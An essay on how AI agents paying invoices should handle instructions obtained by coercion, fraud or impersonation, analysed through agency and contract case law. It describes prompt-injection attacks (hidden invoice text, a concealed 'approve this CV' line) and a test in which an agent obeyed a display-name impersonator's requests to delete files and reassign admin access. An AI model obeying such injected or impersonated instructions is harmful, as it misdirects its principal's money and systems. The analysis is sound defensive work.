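# How AI agents should treat instructions obtained by coercion or fraud

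## How an instruction can pass every check and still be defective

An AI agent is software that carries out tasks for a person or an organisation, such as reading mail, operating other programs and spending money. Before acting on an instruction, it can check who sent it and whether the sender has permission to give it. An instruction can pass both checks even if the sender was threatened or deceived, or was a stranger using someone else's account. Banks, courts and employers have long dealt with this problem among people. How AI agents should handle it is a newer question, and a practical one now that they can pay bills.

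A small firm might let an AI agent pay routine invoices under £1,000. The agent receives an instruction to pay a regular supplier's £840 invoice using new bank details. The supplier exists, the firm owes the money, and the amount is under the limit, so the agent pays. Ten days later the supplier asks when its money is coming, and the firm discovers that the new account belongs to a thief. Arzu Abbasova sketches a case of this kind in *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from RUSI, a London security think tank.

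People fall for the same request without any AI involved. According to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, criminals took £41.3 million in 2,305 "invoice and mandate" scams in 2025, and 68% of that money came from business accounts. IC3, the FBI's centre for internet crime complaints, puts 2025 losses from business email compromise (fraud run through hijacked or imitated company mail) at $3 billion, second only to investment fraud. The British figures average roughly £23,000 per business case, so a £1,000 limit would have stopped the typical one, but it would not stop a thief who asks for £840, whether once or every week.

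### Authority and the checks on it

In the law of agency, the firm is the principal, and whoever acts on its behalf is its agent. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of American common law, agency arises when the principal and the agent both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under its control.

Actual authority is the power to act that the principal really gave the agent. An agent has it when, "at the time of taking action", the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the act. It extends to things the principal left unsaid. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a principal who asks an agent to send a document by overnight mail without naming a courier, which leaves the agent free to choose one. Similarly, an owner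 who says "pay the routine invoices" lets the agent choose the day. It is much less obvious that she has also let the agent accept a changed account number.

OpenCasebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) distinguishes actual authority, which rests on the agent's reasonable belief, from apparent authority, which rests on the third party's, and says either belief must trace back to the principal. If the firm's owner tells her bank that the agent may make payments, but privately tells the agent never to change a payee, the bank, unaware of that limit, may be entitled to treat the agent's orders as the firm's. A stranger who just claims to speak for the firm has neither kind of authority.

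Agency law fits software only loosely. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a language model has no legal personality and cannot consent to being anyone's agent. Riedl and Desai add that the penalties that discipline human agents do not apply to it. Someone else therefore has to answer for what it does. *Law at the Speed of AI*, by Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), cites the Canadian case of Moffatt v Air Canada, in which the airline argued unsuccessfully that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Agency law does not bind the software, but it is still useful as a detailed account of what a principal may expect from someone acting in its name.

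In computer security, authentication is the check on who, or which account, sent an instruction. The *Glossary* from NIST, the American standards agency, defines it as a process in which someone proves possession and control of an authenticator, such as a password, that belongs to an account. The process proves only that the person controls the authenticator, and their identity is inferred from that.

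Authorization is the principal's permission for an act. Security engineers also use the word more narrowly, for what NIST describes as a decision to grant access, usually an automatic one. A bank's system may grant access for a payment that the owner never freely permitted. Authorization is defective when it passes the agent's checks but somebody obtained it by duress, deception or impersonation. Blycha and colleagues observe that the protocols through which AI agents now connect to tools and to each other can establish that an agent had technical permission, but not whether anyone validly granted the authority behind it.

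### Five defects in one payment

In the £840 example, someone could be impersonating the owner. UK Finance describes two ways criminals pose as the boss in what it calls CEO fraud. They break into the company's email system, or they use spoofing software to make a message look like the boss's. A thief inside the owner's account passes authentication. The check has worked as designed, because the sender does control the account, but it can't show who is using it. A thief who only fakes a message from her would fail a proper check, so he needs the agent to rely on something weaker.

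*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a collection of case studies on AI agents, describes a tester who changed a display name on the chat service Discord to match that of an agent's owner. In the channel where the tester and the agent had already been talking, the agent compared user IDs and caught the switch. But in a new private channel, it accepted the name and complied with requests to shut down, delete files and reassign administrator access.

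Now suppose the firm's bookkeeper uses his own login to tell the AI agent to replace the supplier's account number with his own. Authentication correctly identifies him and confirms that he is using the account the owner gave him. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an agent must follow lawful instructions from the principal and from "persons designated by the principal", so if the owner told the AI agent to take supplier details from the bookkeeper, its job is to obey him. But the bookkeeper is also an agent of the firm, with a duty not to use its property for his own purposes, and his login can't show whether he is breaching that duty.

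A business owner may tell her AI agent to pay £840 into an account she believes is her supplier's, because a fraudster posing as the supplier has written to her. The agent can confirm that she is the owner and that she authorised the payment, but no check on her will reveal that the account isn't the supplier's. A call to the supplier on a number already in the firm's files probably would. This is the usual form of the invoice scam, and UK Finance thinks businesses are exposed to it because they regularly make large genuine payments, among which a false one is hard to spot.

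Duress is pressure, by force or improper threat, that leaves a person no reasonable choice but to comply. An owner under duress has no false belief to correct, and she may know exactly who will receive the money. Stronger authentication does not help, because someone who can force her to type an instruction can also force her to scan her fingerprint. NIST defines reauthentication as confirming a person's continued presence and "intent to be authenticated", and a frightened owner can supply both. A confirmation call would expose an impersonator, but a threatened owner will say yes. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026), a theoretical paper on consent and coordination among agents, makes the general point that a recorded authorization does not by itself show that the act was informed, competent or uncoerced.

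In the last variation, nobody at the firm gives the instruction. The invoice contains text, invisible to a human reader, that tells the AI agent to use a new account. This is prompt injection, in which someone places text in material the agent reads so that the agent takes it for an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides "approve this CV" in a CV that a recruiter's software will read. He explains that the attack works because a language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far and makes no inherent distinction between instructions it should follow and data it should only process.

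Such text is an attack more because of its source than its wording. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes prompt injection as an attempt to redirect an agent through content that has no authority to issue the instructions it contains. The supplier may bill the firm, and may even be the right party to provide its own bank details, but it has no authority to order the firm's agent to pay.

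Authentication can mislead here because the agent works inside the owner's login, so each request carries her identity. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) explains this for agents that operate a web browser. The bank can't tell from a valid session who chose the account number. Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy. It uses one party's authority on a target chosen by another, and nothing checks that the authority was meant for that target. The original example was a compiler, a program that translates code, which had permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote it.

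The text doesn't need to be hidden or look like a command, either. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) point out in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that an email contains no rogue instruction if it asks for a refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. Whether the request is legitimate depends only on whether the approval is real. They built 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in one clause, where one email claimed an authority that the other did not. They then tested two injection detectors on them, Meta's Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, which scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. The poor result is hardly surprising, since the detectors saw only the email, which could not show whether the claim was true.

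Injection also differs from the other frauds because the thief deceives only the software. The owner gave her permission freely and knowingly weeks earlier, so the dispute is about what that permission covered. RUSI's commentary distinguishes authority to pay existing suppliers using verified bank details from wider discretion to choose recipients, and finds British payment rules unclear about which of these a customer consents to when setting up an agent.

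### Before, during and after the act

How much an agent can do about any of these defects depends on when it gets the evidence. Before the payment is made, the £840 is still in the firm's account, and the agent can check, wait or decline. Asking a question at that stage usually just makes the payment late.

An agent has fewer options once it has started to act. The payment may already be in a queue, or the agent may have paid one of three invoices to the new account when the supplier sends a worried message. The agent's authority can end at this point even if nobody withdraws it. According to the American Law Institute, a revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it, but actual authority also ends in circumstances from which the agent "should reasonably conclude that the principal no longer would assent". An agent is therefore wrong to keep paying just because nobody has told it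 to stop.

Once someone discovers the defect, the agent can no longer refuse payments it has already made. It can still withhold further payments to that account, tell the owner and the bank, and preserve the record of what it received and did. Telling the bank also matters legally, because apparent authority can outlast actual authority and ends only when the third party can no longer reasonably believe that actual authority exists. Until the bank learns of the problem, it may keep honouring orders that the owner no longer wants.

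### Judging the agent on what it knew

An agent can act properly on a defective authorization. Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes when it acts, and a later discovery does not change what it had reason to believe then. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies this to a government department whose AI agent may refund fees of up to 5,000 rupees. A refund within that limit is within the agent's actual authority even if the claim behind it was false. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make a similar point on technical grounds. An agent often cannot tell a true claim from an invented one with the evidence it has when it must decide. A rule strict enough to stop every invented claim will also block true ones, such as a real supplier's notice that it has changed banks.

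This defence has limits. The belief has to be reasonable, and a changed account number is about the best-known warning sign in invoice fraud. In law, such facts can put a person on inquiry, meaning that they are suspicious enough that the person must check before acting. Judging an AI agent only on what it knew also creates a bad incentive, because the firm decides what it knows. Blycha and colleagues describe two payment agents whose spending limits and delegations are recorded on paper or in separate systems that neither agent can read while it works. An agent with no access to the supplier's old account number cannot notice that the new one is new. That is a fault in the agent's setup, and a fair test would have to count what the agent could have looked up if its owner had given it access.

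Even if the agent is not to blame, the status of the instruction and who bears the £840 still have to be settled. This requires knowing which defects make an instruction void, so that it never counted as the firm's, and which make it voidable, so that it stands until the firm chooses to undo it. The impersonated owner gave no instruction, but the threatened owner did, and an agent that obeyed her did what she told it to do. It also matters who must notice the defect. An impersonated owner can object as soon as she sees the payment, while a deceived owner has no reason to object until the supplier complains. A threatened owner has known from the start but may be unable to say so, in which case only the agent and the bank can act.

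## Duress, deception and impersonation in contract law

Contract law divides defective agreements into void ones, which never had legal effect, and voidable ones, which the wronged party may set aside or keep. The difference matters most to people outside the contract. If a fraudster gets a car under a voidable contract and sells it to an honest buyer before the owner sets the contract aside, the buyer can usually keep it. If the contract was void, the fraudster never owned the car, and the buyer must return it or pay its value.

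The standard summary of the American rules is the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, which the American Law Institute published in 1981. Open Casebook's *Defenses*, a set of teaching materials, reprints the sections on duress with the drafters' comments and invented examples. English law is similar, but judges have developed its tests case by case.

### Force, threats and lies

Section 174 of the Restatement deals with physical compulsion. In the drafters' example, A demands that B sign a contract, and B refuses. A then seizes B's hand and forces it to write B's name. There is no contract, because B was "a mere mechanical instrument" and never intended the act that looks like agreement. The result is the same whether the other party or an outsider uses the force.

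Threats are more common. Under section 175, a contract is voidable if an improper threat induced the victim to agree and left her no reasonable alternative. This rule covers even a threat to kill, because the victim still decides to sign, although nobody had the right to force that decision on her. If A says he will kill B's employee unless B sells him some land, B can cancel the sale or hold A to it. LibreTexts' *Duress and Undue Influence*, an online textbook chapter, says that a threat of bodily harm makes the contract void, but that conflicts with the drafters' examples.

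The drafters take a practical view of what counts as a reasonable alternative. Suppose a supplier agrees a price, then threatens to withhold the goods unless the buyer pays more. The buyer can undo the increase if they urgently needed the goods and gave in after looking elsewhere and finding none. They cannot undo it if they could have found the goods elsewhere but never tried.

Section 176 sets out which threats are improper. However fair the resulting deal, it is improper to threaten to commit a crime, to have someone prosecuted (even if they are guilty), or to sue in bad faith, or to make a threat that breaches the duty of good faith under a contract with the victim. Some other threats are improper only if the deal is unfair. The drafters' typical example is a threat to publish embarrassing information, where publication would hurt the victim without much benefiting the person making the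 threat.

Desperation alone does not amount to duress. In occupied Greece in April 1942, Eugenia Demotsis borrowed 500,000 drachmas, which she later valued at $25, and promised to repay $2,000. A Texas appeal court awarded the lender the full $2,000 plus interest in 1949. She had disputed the value of what she received and had not argued duress, but it is hard to see what threat she could have cited, since the war had cut her off from her money and the lender had only taken advantage of her situation.

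The Restatement grades deception in much the same way. Section 163 covers lies about what a person is signing. Suppose a visitor asks a shop owner to sign for a parcel, and the electronic pad puts her signature on a contract to sell the shop. She has not agreed to anything if she didn't know what she was signing and had no reasonable opportunity to find out. Section 164 covers lies that persuade someone to accept a deal she understands, such as buying a van after the seller has lied about its mileage. That contract is voidable if the lie was fraudulent or material and the buyer was justified in relying on it.

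The van's buyer has a contract even though she never meant to buy a worn-out van. Lord Nicholls explained why in the House of Lords' *Shogun Finance Ltd v Hudson* (2003), an impersonation case in which he dissented on the outcome. Someone who acts on false information has still formed an intention, he reasoned, because "fraud can destroy legal rights; it cannot destroy facts." The law responds by letting her escape the consequences.

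### One sale, with and without notice

The person who makes the threat is often not the other party to the contract. Suppose a man threatens to burn down his sister's house unless she sells a field to a neighbour for $100,000. The neighbour, who does not know about the threat, signs the contract and promises to pay. Under section 175, the sister cannot undo the sale, though she may have a claim against her brother.

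The woman who was threatened can undo the contract if the neighbour knew about the threat, or had reason to know, when he signed. If the brother answered every question for her and she wept through the signing, a court might well decide that the neighbour should have realised. If he had no reason to know until after he signed, she can't undo the contract even if he hasn't yet paid, because his promise to pay already counts as giving value. But if the brother physically forced her hand across the page, there is no contract, however honest the neighbour was.

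The rule for an outsider's lies is similar. Both rules protect the innocent person who relied on the deal in good faith and leave the other innocent person with the loss. This is hard on the sister, but without such a rule, buyers would have to investigate a seller's family before they could safely buy a field.

### How much the threat must have mattered

People often give in for several reasons at once. Alexander Barton, the managing director of an Australian company, signed a deed to buy out its chairman, Alexander Armstrong, who had threatened to have him murdered. The trial judge found that Armstrong had made the threats, but that Barton signed mainly because he thought the deal was commercially necessary. The appeal court in New South Wales held Barton to the deed because he had not proved that he would have refused to sign if he had not been threatened.

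In *Barton v Armstrong* (1973), the Privy Council, the London court that then heard final appeals from Australia, reversed that decision. It held that the threats needed to be only one of Barton's reasons for signing, even if he might have signed without them. Armstrong had to prove that they had contributed nothing. The Restatement's test is slightly stricter because the threat must have contributed substantially. It also depends on the threat's effect on the actual victim, not on a sensible person. If A threatens to poison B, and B is timid enough to believe a threat that most people would dismiss, B can still cancel the contract.

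Under either test, a good business reason for an instruction does not rule out duress. An AI agent that checked only whether a payment made commercial sense would have found nothing wrong with Barton's deed.

### Threats to do something lawful

Times Travel was a small family travel agency in Birmingham. It depended almost entirely on selling tickets for Pakistan International Airlines, then the only airline flying directly between Britain and Pakistan. In 2012, when many agents were claiming unpaid commission, the airline gave notice to end its contracts and cut Times Travel's fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60. Both steps were lawful. The airline then offered a new contract, on condition that the agency gave up its claims. Times Travel signed, and two years later sued for the commission, arguing that it had signed under duress.

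The agency won in the High Court but lost on appeal, and the UK Supreme Court also ruled against it in *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021). All five justices accepted that a threat to do something lawful can amount to duress. Lord Hodge, writing for four of them, found that English courts had recognised such duress in only two situations.

In the first, someone who knows of a crime by the victim or the victim's close relative threatens to report it unless given a benefit. In an 1866 case, bankers used a son's forgery of his father's signature to make the father take on the debt. In the second, someone facing a legal claim uses reprehensible means to manoeuvre the claimant into dropping it. In Lord Hodge's example, shipowners broke a contract to carry scrap metal to China. They promised a substitute ship and full compensation, so the customers didn't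 look for another vessel. When it was too late to find one, the owners refused to supply the ship unless the customers waived their claims.

The airline had exploited its monopoly but had done nothing comparable, and it believed in good faith that it had a defence to the claims. Lord Burrows, the fifth justice, would have gone further and found duress if the airline had known it had no defence and had deliberately made the agency more vulnerable. Lord Hodge thought this would make commercial settlements too uncertain, because companies often settle without a clear idea of who is legally right.

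An American court might have sided with the agency. In one of the Restatement's examples, an employer threatens to dismiss an employee unless she drops a claim against it. Her contract lets the employer dismiss her at will, but her release of the claim is voidable because the threat breaches a duty of good faith. Lord Hodge pointed out that English contract law has no such general duty. Two competent courts could therefore disagree about the same signed agreement even with all the facts, so it would be unreasonable to expect an AI agent to settle the question before sending the paperwork.

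### Impersonation

In June 1996, a man walked into a car showroom in Leicester, gave his name as Patel and said he wanted a Mitsubishi Shogun, according to the Court of Appeal's judgment, published by the legal archive BAILII. He produced a stolen driving licence. The Law Gazette's *Shogun Finance Ltd v Hudson* reports that the person named on the licence passed the finance company's credit check and the company approved the deal. The man signed in Patel's name, drove away, sold the car to a Mr Hudson and disappeared.

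Hudson relied on a statute that protects a private buyer who acquires a car in good faith from the "debtor" under a hire-purchase agreement. In *Shogun Finance Limited v Hudson*, three of the five judges held that the impostor was not the debtor and had no title to pass on, so Hudson lost. Mondaq's *Fraud and the Hire Purchase Act* (2004) explains the majority's reasoning. A court identifies the parties to a written contract by reading it, and this one named Mr Patel. In spoken dealings, courts strongly presume that people mean to contract with the person in front of them, even if he has lied about who he is.

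Lord Nicholls thought there was no real difference between two Victorian frauds that the law treated differently. In one, a crook ordered brass wire on notepaper that made him look like a big manufacturer. That contract was voidable, so the wire company could not recover its goods from the firm that later bought them. In the other, a crook obtained 250 dozen handkerchiefs by posing as Blenkiron, a real and respected firm. That contract was void, and the honest buyer of the handkerchiefs had to pay for them. Both crooks pretended to be creditworthy, one by lying about his own business and the other by using someone else's name.

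Lord Nicholls's position is stronger if the aim is to divide losses fairly among strangers, but the distinction he rejected is useful for an agent. An instruction that an owner gives because she believes a lie is still her instruction, unlike one that a thief gives in her name. Shogun Finance's credit check had also worked correctly, but it was a check on the man being impersonated, not the man in the showroom.

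### When a lender must suspect

Pressure that falls short of duress can still let the victim undo an agreement. In 1964, California police arrested a schoolteacher, Donald Odorizzi. By his account, he had gone 40 hours without sleep when his principal and the district superintendent came to his apartment, told him there was no time to consult a lawyer, and threatened to start dismissal proceedings unless he resigned. He resigned. An appeal court held that this was not duress because the threat was lawful, but it let him argue undue influence, the unfair use of one person's influence over another.

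In *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), the House of Lords dealt with undue influence by someone outside the contract. All eight appeals involved wives who had put up their share of the family home as security for their husbands' business debts. The wives said their husbands had pressured or misled them, and most were trying to stop a bank from taking the house. The banks had obtained their contracts after somebody else applied the pressure.

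English law does not usually require one party to a deal to check whether the other agreed freely, but the judges made an exception for some guarantees. A bank is put on inquiry whenever a wife offers to guarantee her husband's debts, even if nothing about the couple looks wrong. The same applies to every guarantor whose relationship with the debtor is not commercial. Lord Nicholls, who gave the leading opinion, wanted a test that banks could apply without investigating anyone's feelings. An earlier case had covered a junior employee who gave an unlimited guarantee for her employer's overdraft and put up her flat as security.

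He admitted that "put on inquiry" was a misnomer. A bank does not have to find out whether the husband has bullied his wife. Lord Nicholls thought the necessary questions would outrage most wives, cost a lot and prove little. The bank must make sure instead that somebody explains the deal to her. If it wants a solicitor to do this, it must:

- write to the wife directly, tell her that it wants a solicitor's confirmation so that she cannot later dispute the deal, and ask her to choose the solicitor
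- wait for her own reply before going ahead
- send the solicitor the financial facts, including the husband's current debts and the terms of the new loan
- tell the solicitor about any suspicion that her husband has misled her or that she is not acting freely
- get the solicitor's written confirmation that he has advised her

The solicitor must meet the wife without her husband, explain in plain language that she could lose her home, and make clear that the decision is hers. A bank that follows these steps can normally enforce the guarantee even if the solicitor did a poor job, unless it knew or should have realised that she had not had proper advice. If the bank skips them, the law treats it as having known about any undue influence or misrepresentation by the husband.

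Lord Bingham expected the procedure to remove almost all the risk that a husband had misled his wife about the facts, but he thought it would only reduce the risk of coercion to an acceptable level. An explanation helps a wife who has been told lies, but a frightened wife may already understand the deal. The judges had no figures for either effect. The wives' lawyers argued that the existing system of legal advice was a charade, and the House of Lords responded by spelling out what solicitors had to do.

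### What carries over to an agent

The neighbour, Mr Hudson and the banks all wanted to keep something for themselves. The law protects an honest buyer because he has given or promised something in return. An AI agent gives nothing of its own and has nothing to keep. Its good faith may clear it of blame, but does not entitle it to hold the owner to an instruction she gave under threat. Before the agent has acted, the owner hardly needs the law of duress, because a principal can generally withdraw an agent's authority without proving that anyone threatened her.

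The distinction between void and voidable instructions starts to matter once the agent has dealt with somebody else, but even then the status of the instruction may not determine the status of the deal. Suppose a thief inside the owner's account tells her purchasing agent to order ten laptops from a regular supplier. The owner gave no instruction, but the supplier dealt with the firm's real agent and had every reason to think it was authorised, so the firm may have to pay because of the agent's apparent authority. The firm cannot rely on *Shogun*, because the contract names the right buyer.

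The degrees of pressure help sort out the consequences of a coerced instruction, but they are little help to an agent deciding what to do in the moment. If a robber presses the owner's finger against a phone to approve a payment, the law would treat it like a signature made by a seized hand, and the approval is void. If he threatens her until she approves it herself, the approval is voidable, but the agent receives the same signal in both cases.

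Section 163 is more useful for preventing problems, because the agent often writes the request that the owner approves. If the screen shows "update supplier record" but the button sends £840, the owner has a good argument that she never agreed to the payment. Her argument is weaker if the amount was in plain view and she didn't look. The screen's designer can largely prevent the problem by showing the payee and the amount.

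*Times Travel* suggests that an agent should be cautious about refusing instructions given under pressure. An agent working for the travel agency could usefully have pointed out how much commission the owners would give up under the waiver. If they still told it to send the signed contract, it should have sent it. They were choosing between a bad contract and probable ruin, and an agent that refused because they were reluctant would have made that choice for them.

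The *Etridge* threshold suits AI agents because it depends on the kind of transaction, so the agent doesn't have to guess anyone's state of mind. For a payment agent, a similar trigger might be the first payment to a changed account number. The bank must contact the wife directly and pass any suspicions to her solicitor, which also suggests how an agent could check a suspect instruction.

But those steps are the minimum a lender must take to protect its own security, and an agent owes its principal more. The solicitor is a better model because, when advising the wife, he owes his duties to her alone. The Court of Appeal had wanted solicitors to satisfy themselves that a client was free from improper influence, and to stop acting for her if they could not. The House of Lords rejected this as a general rule, since an adult may make an unwise bargain for her own reasons. A solicitor should stop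 acting only when it is "glaringly obvious" that someone is grievously wronging her.

This seems a sensible starting point for AI agents too, although a private meeting that suits a mortgage would be excessive for an £840 invoice. The comparison is also weaker when it comes to payment, because the solicitor only advises and somebody else moves the money. A bank acting on its customer's order both checks and pays, so *Philipp v Barclays*, a 2023 case about a deceived customer, is a closer match on that point.

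The rule that the victim chooses whether to undo the deal applies to AI agents almost unchanged. An agent that discovers the brother's threat should not cancel the sale of the field on its own. The sister may be happy with the price, or she may be afraid of what her brother will do if the sale collapses. However, she loses her right to cancel if she approves the deal once she is free to choose, and she may also lose it if an honest buyer later acquires the field.

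Speed mattered in *Car & Universal Finance v Caldwell*, a 1960s English case reproduced in legalguide.ie's *Misrep Remedies*. A man sold his car to a rogue whose cheque bounced, and he could not find the rogue to tell him the sale was off. He told the police and a motoring organisation instead, and the courts held that this was enough to end the contract. An agent can help by telling its principal about the fraud quickly and holding back anything it has not yet delivered while she decides whether to end the contract.

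## Philipp v Barclays: a real instruction from a deceived customer

In March 2018, Fiona Philipp told Barclays to send £700,000 from her account to two companies in the United Arab Emirates. Fraudsters had convinced her and her husband Robin that this would protect their savings from criminals. The money went to the fraudsters, and the couple never got it back. Mrs Philipp sued the bank, arguing that it should have noticed the signs of fraud and held the payments, but the UK Supreme Court rejected that claim in 2023. Barclays was in much the same position as an AI agent whose owner has believed a lie, because Mrs Philipp was the real customer, gave the orders in person and meant them.

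### How the fraud worked

According to the couple's account, which Judge Russen set out in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2021), someone rang Dr Philipp in late February about a suspicious payment of about £10,000 from his account at another bank, HSBC. The caller did work for HSBC's fraud team. But when Dr Philipp rang back what he thought was the same department, he reached a man who claimed to work for the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator. The man said that he and the National Crime Agency were investigating dishonest staff at HSBC, including the original caller, and at Tilney, which managed Dr Philipp's investments. He told Dr Philipp to move his money to "safe accounts" until the arrests. To settle any doubts, he had Dr Philipp look up the National Crime Agency's number on its website, and an accomplice then called from what appeared to be that number.

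On 5 March, a detective named Mandy Claridge visited the couple and told them she believed they were victims of fraud. The fraudster had rung minutes earlier to warn them that the police might come, and he listened to the visit through Dr Philipp's mobile phone. The couple told Claridge they did not want to discuss it. An accomplice later called, apparently from the detective's number, and said that the National Crime Agency was a higher authority than the local police. The same day, Dr Philipp arranged to move £950,000 from Tilney to his wife's Barclays account.

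Mrs Philipp ordered the first payment, of £400,000, at a Bristol branch on 10 March. Her husband falsely told the cashier that he had dealt with the receiving company before. She ordered the second, of £300,000, at another branch three days later. Before releasing each payment, the bank asked her by phone whether she had made the request and wanted to go ahead, and she said yes.

The police returned on 15 March, and the couple turned them away again. The next day, the police warned Barclays directly, which froze the account. When Mrs Philipp tried to send another £250,000 on 19 March, the bank refused. The couple rang its fraud department to get the block lifted, claiming they would lose a contract if the money did not go that day.

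### Why asking again did not help

The confirmation calls established that Mrs Philipp had given the orders and still wanted the payments made. But she believed the same story on the phone as she had in the branch, and a request to confirm the payment gave her no reason to doubt it. At the fraudster's suggestion, she returned the first call on the landline so that he could listen through the mobile.

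A specific warning might have done more. For payments over £10,000, Barclays staff were supposed to follow a script. They had to ask whether anyone else had requested the payment, and explain that neither a bank nor the police would ever ask a customer to move money to a "safe account". That was almost exactly what had happened to Mrs Philipp. Barclays said its staff had followed the script, while Mrs Philipp said they had asked her no such questions, and the courts did not have to decide who was right. Even a well-delivered warning might have failed, since the couple had already dismissed one from a detective in their home.

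The deception ended because outsiders kept intervening. Two old friends of Dr Philipp heard about the supposed investigation and told him it was a scam. One of them had not seen him so angry in 33 years. The friends went to HSBC and Tilney without telling him, and the detective joined them at Tilney, which blocked further transfers. On 26 March, 16 days after the first order at the Bristol branch, she visited the couple for a third time, and they finally accepted that she was right. Barclays had meanwhile kept the last £250,000 from reaching the fraudsters by refusing to send it, while its customer was still insisting that it should.

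### The Supreme Court's reasoning

Barclays asked the courts to dismiss the claim without a trial, arguing that it had no duty to hold the payments even if it had reasonable grounds to believe that someone was defrauding Philipp. Judge Russen agreed, the Court of Appeal did not, and the Supreme Court sided with the judge. Lord Leggatt gave the Supreme Court's reasons in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), and the other four justices agreed with him.

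He began by explaining that the money in a bank account belongs to the bank, which owes the customer an equal debt. When she orders a payment, the bank acts as her agent under terms known as its mandate. If it pays outside the mandate, it cannot deduct the money from her account. If she gives a clear order within the mandate and has enough money, the bank must pay promptly, however unwise the payment is. The duty is strict, although the two sides can agree to change it.

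A bank must also use reasonable care and skill, and Mrs Philipp relied on this. But Lord Leggatt held that the duty of care applies only where an order leaves the bank something to decide, such as how to send the money or what an ambiguous instruction means. In a 1926 case, a customer sent a telegram to stop a cheque, giving the correct payee and amount but the wrong cheque number. The Court of Appeal held that the bank should have asked what he meant before it paid. The House of Lords disagreed on the facts but not the principle. Mrs Philipp's order was clear, so on this view the bank had nothing to clarify.

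Her lawyers replied that she had not "really" intended to send money to criminals. Lord Leggatt followed Lord Nicholls in *Shogun* and held that an intention based on a lie is still real.

Someone tricked into making a payment can usually undo it, but only against the fraudster. Mrs Philipp was entitled to demand her money back from the criminals, though that right may have had little practical value. She could not cancel her order to Barclays afterwards, because the bank had not deceived her and its authority to pay did not depend on her having a good reason to pay.

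This seems harsher than the American rule on the threatened sister's field, under which a neighbour who had reason to know about the threat could not enforce the sale. The Supreme Court also considered what would follow if Barclays had reason to suspect the fraud. Perhaps the best explanation is that the neighbour was trying to acquire a field, whereas the bank was carrying out an order it had already promised to obey.

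That promise has limits. A bank need not break the law, for example by moving money that it suspects is criminal property. If it has reasonable grounds to believe that a customer lacks the mental capacity to manage her finances, it may have to make inquiries before paying. Barclays' terms also allowed it to decline a payment that it reasonably thought was connected to fraud, which entitled it to refuse the £250,000. But the term did not require Barclays to refuse such payments, so it did not help Mrs Philipp recover the £700,000.

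Without the term, Barclays might have had to compensate her for any loss its refusal caused. Lord Leggatt cited a New Zealand bank that had held back a payment because it believed it would be assisting a breach of trust. There was no evidence of any wrongdoing, and the New Zealand Supreme Court held that a reasonable belief was no defence. An owner who wants an AI agent to hold suspicious payments would be wise to give it that power in writing beforehand.

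Lord Leggatt left the wider question of who should bear such losses to Parliament, which had just legislated for a refund scheme.

### When a dishonest representative gives the order

Mrs Philipp's lawyers built their argument on the 1988 case *Barclays Bank v Quincecare*. The bank had lent a company money to buy four chemist's shops. The company's chairman, who had authority to give payment orders, stole the money by having it sent through a firm of solicitors to an account in the United States. Mr Justice Steyn held that a bank must not carry out an order while it has reasonable grounds for believing that the order is an attempt to misappropriate the customer's money. The company lost because the bank had no such grounds. In a later case, a company called Singularis won because its investment bank had paid out its money on the orders of its chairman and sole signatory, despite obvious signs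 that he was defrauding it.

Lord Leggatt kept this rule but gave it a different basis. Steyn had assumed that the chairman's order was valid, and weighed the bank's duty to obey it against the duty of care. Lord Leggatt held that such an order is not the company's order, because nobody authorises an agent to rob them. One of his examples was Sir Harold Reckitt, who went abroad and gave his solicitor, Lord Terrington, power to sign cheques "without restriction". Terrington used a cheque to buy himself a Rolls-Royce. The House of Lords decided in 1929 that even those words did not allow him to spend Sir Harold's money on himself.

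A dishonest representative therefore lacks actual authority, but he usually still has apparent authority, because the customer has told the bank to accept his orders. The bank can rely on that apparent authority until it learns something that would make a reasonable banker check. It must then find out whether the customer authorised the payment. If it pays without checking and the order was unauthorised, it cannot debit the customer's account.

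The bookkeeper who swaps a supplier's account number for his own is in the chairman's position. Once the AI agent has reason to suspect him, it should stop and ask the owner, since asking the bookkeeper to confirm would be useless. If a stranger had deceived the owner into sending the same £840 herself, the order would have been valid, although the firm would have lost just as much.

A bank does not have to look for reasons to be suspicious. Bergson (2026) argues in *Tacking fraud* that the duty to inquire arises only when something the bank knows calls for an explanation. He was one of Barclays' barristers in *Philipp*, but the Court of Appeal took the same view of agents' authority in *Giwa v JNFX* in 2025. In an earlier case about a solicitor who gambled away his clients' money, one judge set the threshold at "a serious or real possibility" of fraud, even if fraud was not probable. *Etridge*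 is an exception because it triggers the duty automatically.

A recent case applied the *Quincecare* rule to an impostor's orders. According to RPC's *Payment fraud*, a fraudster impersonated a company director to open an account, collected money from his victims and ordered the company's payment provider, Moorwand, to send it on. The victims sued in the company's name. The trial judge decided that nothing had put Moorwand on inquiry. A High Court judge disagreed, finding that the impostor had no actual authority and that Moorwand had ignored warning signs. Simmons & Simmons' *Court of Appeal reinstates decision of no breach of Quincecare duty* reports that the Court of Appeal restored the trial judge's decision in 2026. A customer may therefore have no claim even when an impostor gave the order, if nothing looked wrong at the time.

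### Reasonable grounds or actual knowledge

Peter Watts, the main editor of the leading English textbook on agency, thinks the *Quincecare* rule puts too heavy a duty on banks. He argues that the customer authorises the bank directly when she tells it to accept her representative's orders, so the representative's dishonesty does not by itself end the bank's authority. In his view, the bank should normally follow the order unless it actually knows that the representative is acting dishonestly or deliberately avoids finding out. Lord Leggatt set out this argument and answered it.

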